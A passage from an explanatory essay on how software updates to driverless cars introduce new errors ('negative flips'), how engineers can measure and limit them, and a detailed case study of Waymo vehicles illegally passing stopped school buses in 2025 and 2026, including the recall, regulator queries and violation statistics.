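New errors can do more harm than old ones. Engineers may have written rules elsewhere in the software to compensate for the old detector's weaknesses but not the new detector's, and pedestrians haven't had a chance to adapt to the new errors. These errors may also mostly affect one group, such as children.

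Negative flips can occur without a deliberate change in design. Gottschalk and colleagues provide indirect evidence of this from pairs of letter-reading networks trained on the same images. Each network misread about 9 per cent of the letters, but only 6.5 per cent were misread by both. Replacing one network with the other would therefore leave accuracy unchanged, but 2.5 per cent of the letters would be negative flips, more than a quarter of the new network's mistakes. The share could be different for a pedestrian detector.

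Developers can reduce negative flips during training by penalising the new network when it departs from the old one's output. The penalty should apply only where the old network was right, or the new one will learn to copy its mistakes. Developers can also average the outputs of several networks, so that any single network's quirks have less influence. That takes more computing power, which is limited in a car.

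Preventing flips can also reduce the improvement. Suppose a penalty cuts the new errors in the example from 150 to 60, but the update now fixes only 140 old errors instead of 250. The total is then 420 errors, compared with 400 without the penalty. Which version is better depends on whether it matters more to reduce total harm or to make nobody worse off, the same disagreement as before. When the difference is this small, there is a good case for the version with fewer new errors, because engineers already know about the 20 extra errors and can work on them next.

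Counting flips in single images is only a start, because many last one frame and don't affect the brakes. To assess safety, engineers need to count encounters in which the old version would have stopped and the new one would hit somebody. These encounters are so rare that measuring their rate also requires a great many miles. Suppose a regulator lets an update add pedestrian crashes at no more than a tenth of the human rate, or one extra crash every 120 million miles. To show by replaying recordings that an update meets this limit, engineers would need encounters from about 360 million miles, with no new crashes among them.

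Replay is much faster than driving, and engineers can skip the empty stretches of road. But recordings become a weaker test as they are reused. If engineers fix every failure that a replay reveals and then replay the same encounters, they have in effect fitted the new version to the test. They need a supply of encounters that no earlier version has been tested on.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

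In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, is out. This case concerns the cars' behavior around buses rather than their detection of pedestrians, and Waymo maintains that their ability to detect and avoid people was unaffected.

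Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release of 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. On this account, the update caused a negative flip. The old feature became dangerous only in combination with the new prediction method, so a test of either one alone could easily have missed the fault.

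Waymo had passed 100 million miles the month before the release, but those miles could not reveal a fault that the release introduced. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first event that the company later traced to the fault. Waymo finished installing a correction eight weeks later, on 17 November, and filed a formal recall of 3,067 systems on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault but no collisions, so crash statistics would have given no warning.

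A test before release might not have caught the fault either. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer describing "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If the cars wrongly passed one bus in 1,500, a trial of 300 encounters would have an 82 per cent chance of missing the fault.

Some evidence doesn't fit the explanation that one update caused the violations. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations, counting from May 2025, three months before the August release. Violations also continued after the correction. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers dated 20 November, counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district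 on 5 November that new software was in place. In one, a student was still in the road. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the new software yet, because the roll-out took until 17 November.

By mid-January the Austin count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Five more violations in eight weeks is a lower rate than before, but those weeks included school holidays. If five of the eight were school weeks, the old rate would have produced 7.5 violations on average, with about a 24 per cent chance of five or fewer. The Austin figures therefore show that the correction hadn't solved the problem by then, but not whether it had helped.

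At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the query was whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. A reliability figure for the service has to include remote assistants' mistakes, which an update to the car's software won't correct.

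Six vehicles passed that bus in all, so human drivers did it too. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's 24, in roughly half a school year, were about 0.7 per cent of the total for that period. If its cars made up more than 0.7 per cent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, they broke the law less often than other drivers did. Nobody outside the company can work that out without knowing how many stopped buses its cars met. NHTSA requested this number in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with the software version in each incident and the role of remote assistants.

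On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, a review of whether a recall corrected the defect, for 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency opened it because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing, reports that the agency treats the total number of incidents as confidential.

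The fact that most incidents came after the correction doesn't mean that the cars got worse. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, whereas nearly a year passed between the correction and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 36 weeks of school. Most incidents would have come after the correction, even though the weekly rate fell by more than 60 per cent. The query is not a finding that the correction failed, but the agency would hardly have opened it if the incidents had stopped.

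Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times. Citations are an incomplete measure of violations, because somebody has to record the violation and issue the citation. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to a citation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

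In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks when a company should stop operating after proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. Austin had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when school buses run, and Waymo refused. Koopman mentions putting safety drivers in the cars as an alternative. Waymo could also have gone back to the software it used before 20 August, which it says didn't have this fault. That would have brought back whatever mistakes the August release had corrected, and only a case-by-case comparison of the two versions could show whether going back would have been worthwhile.
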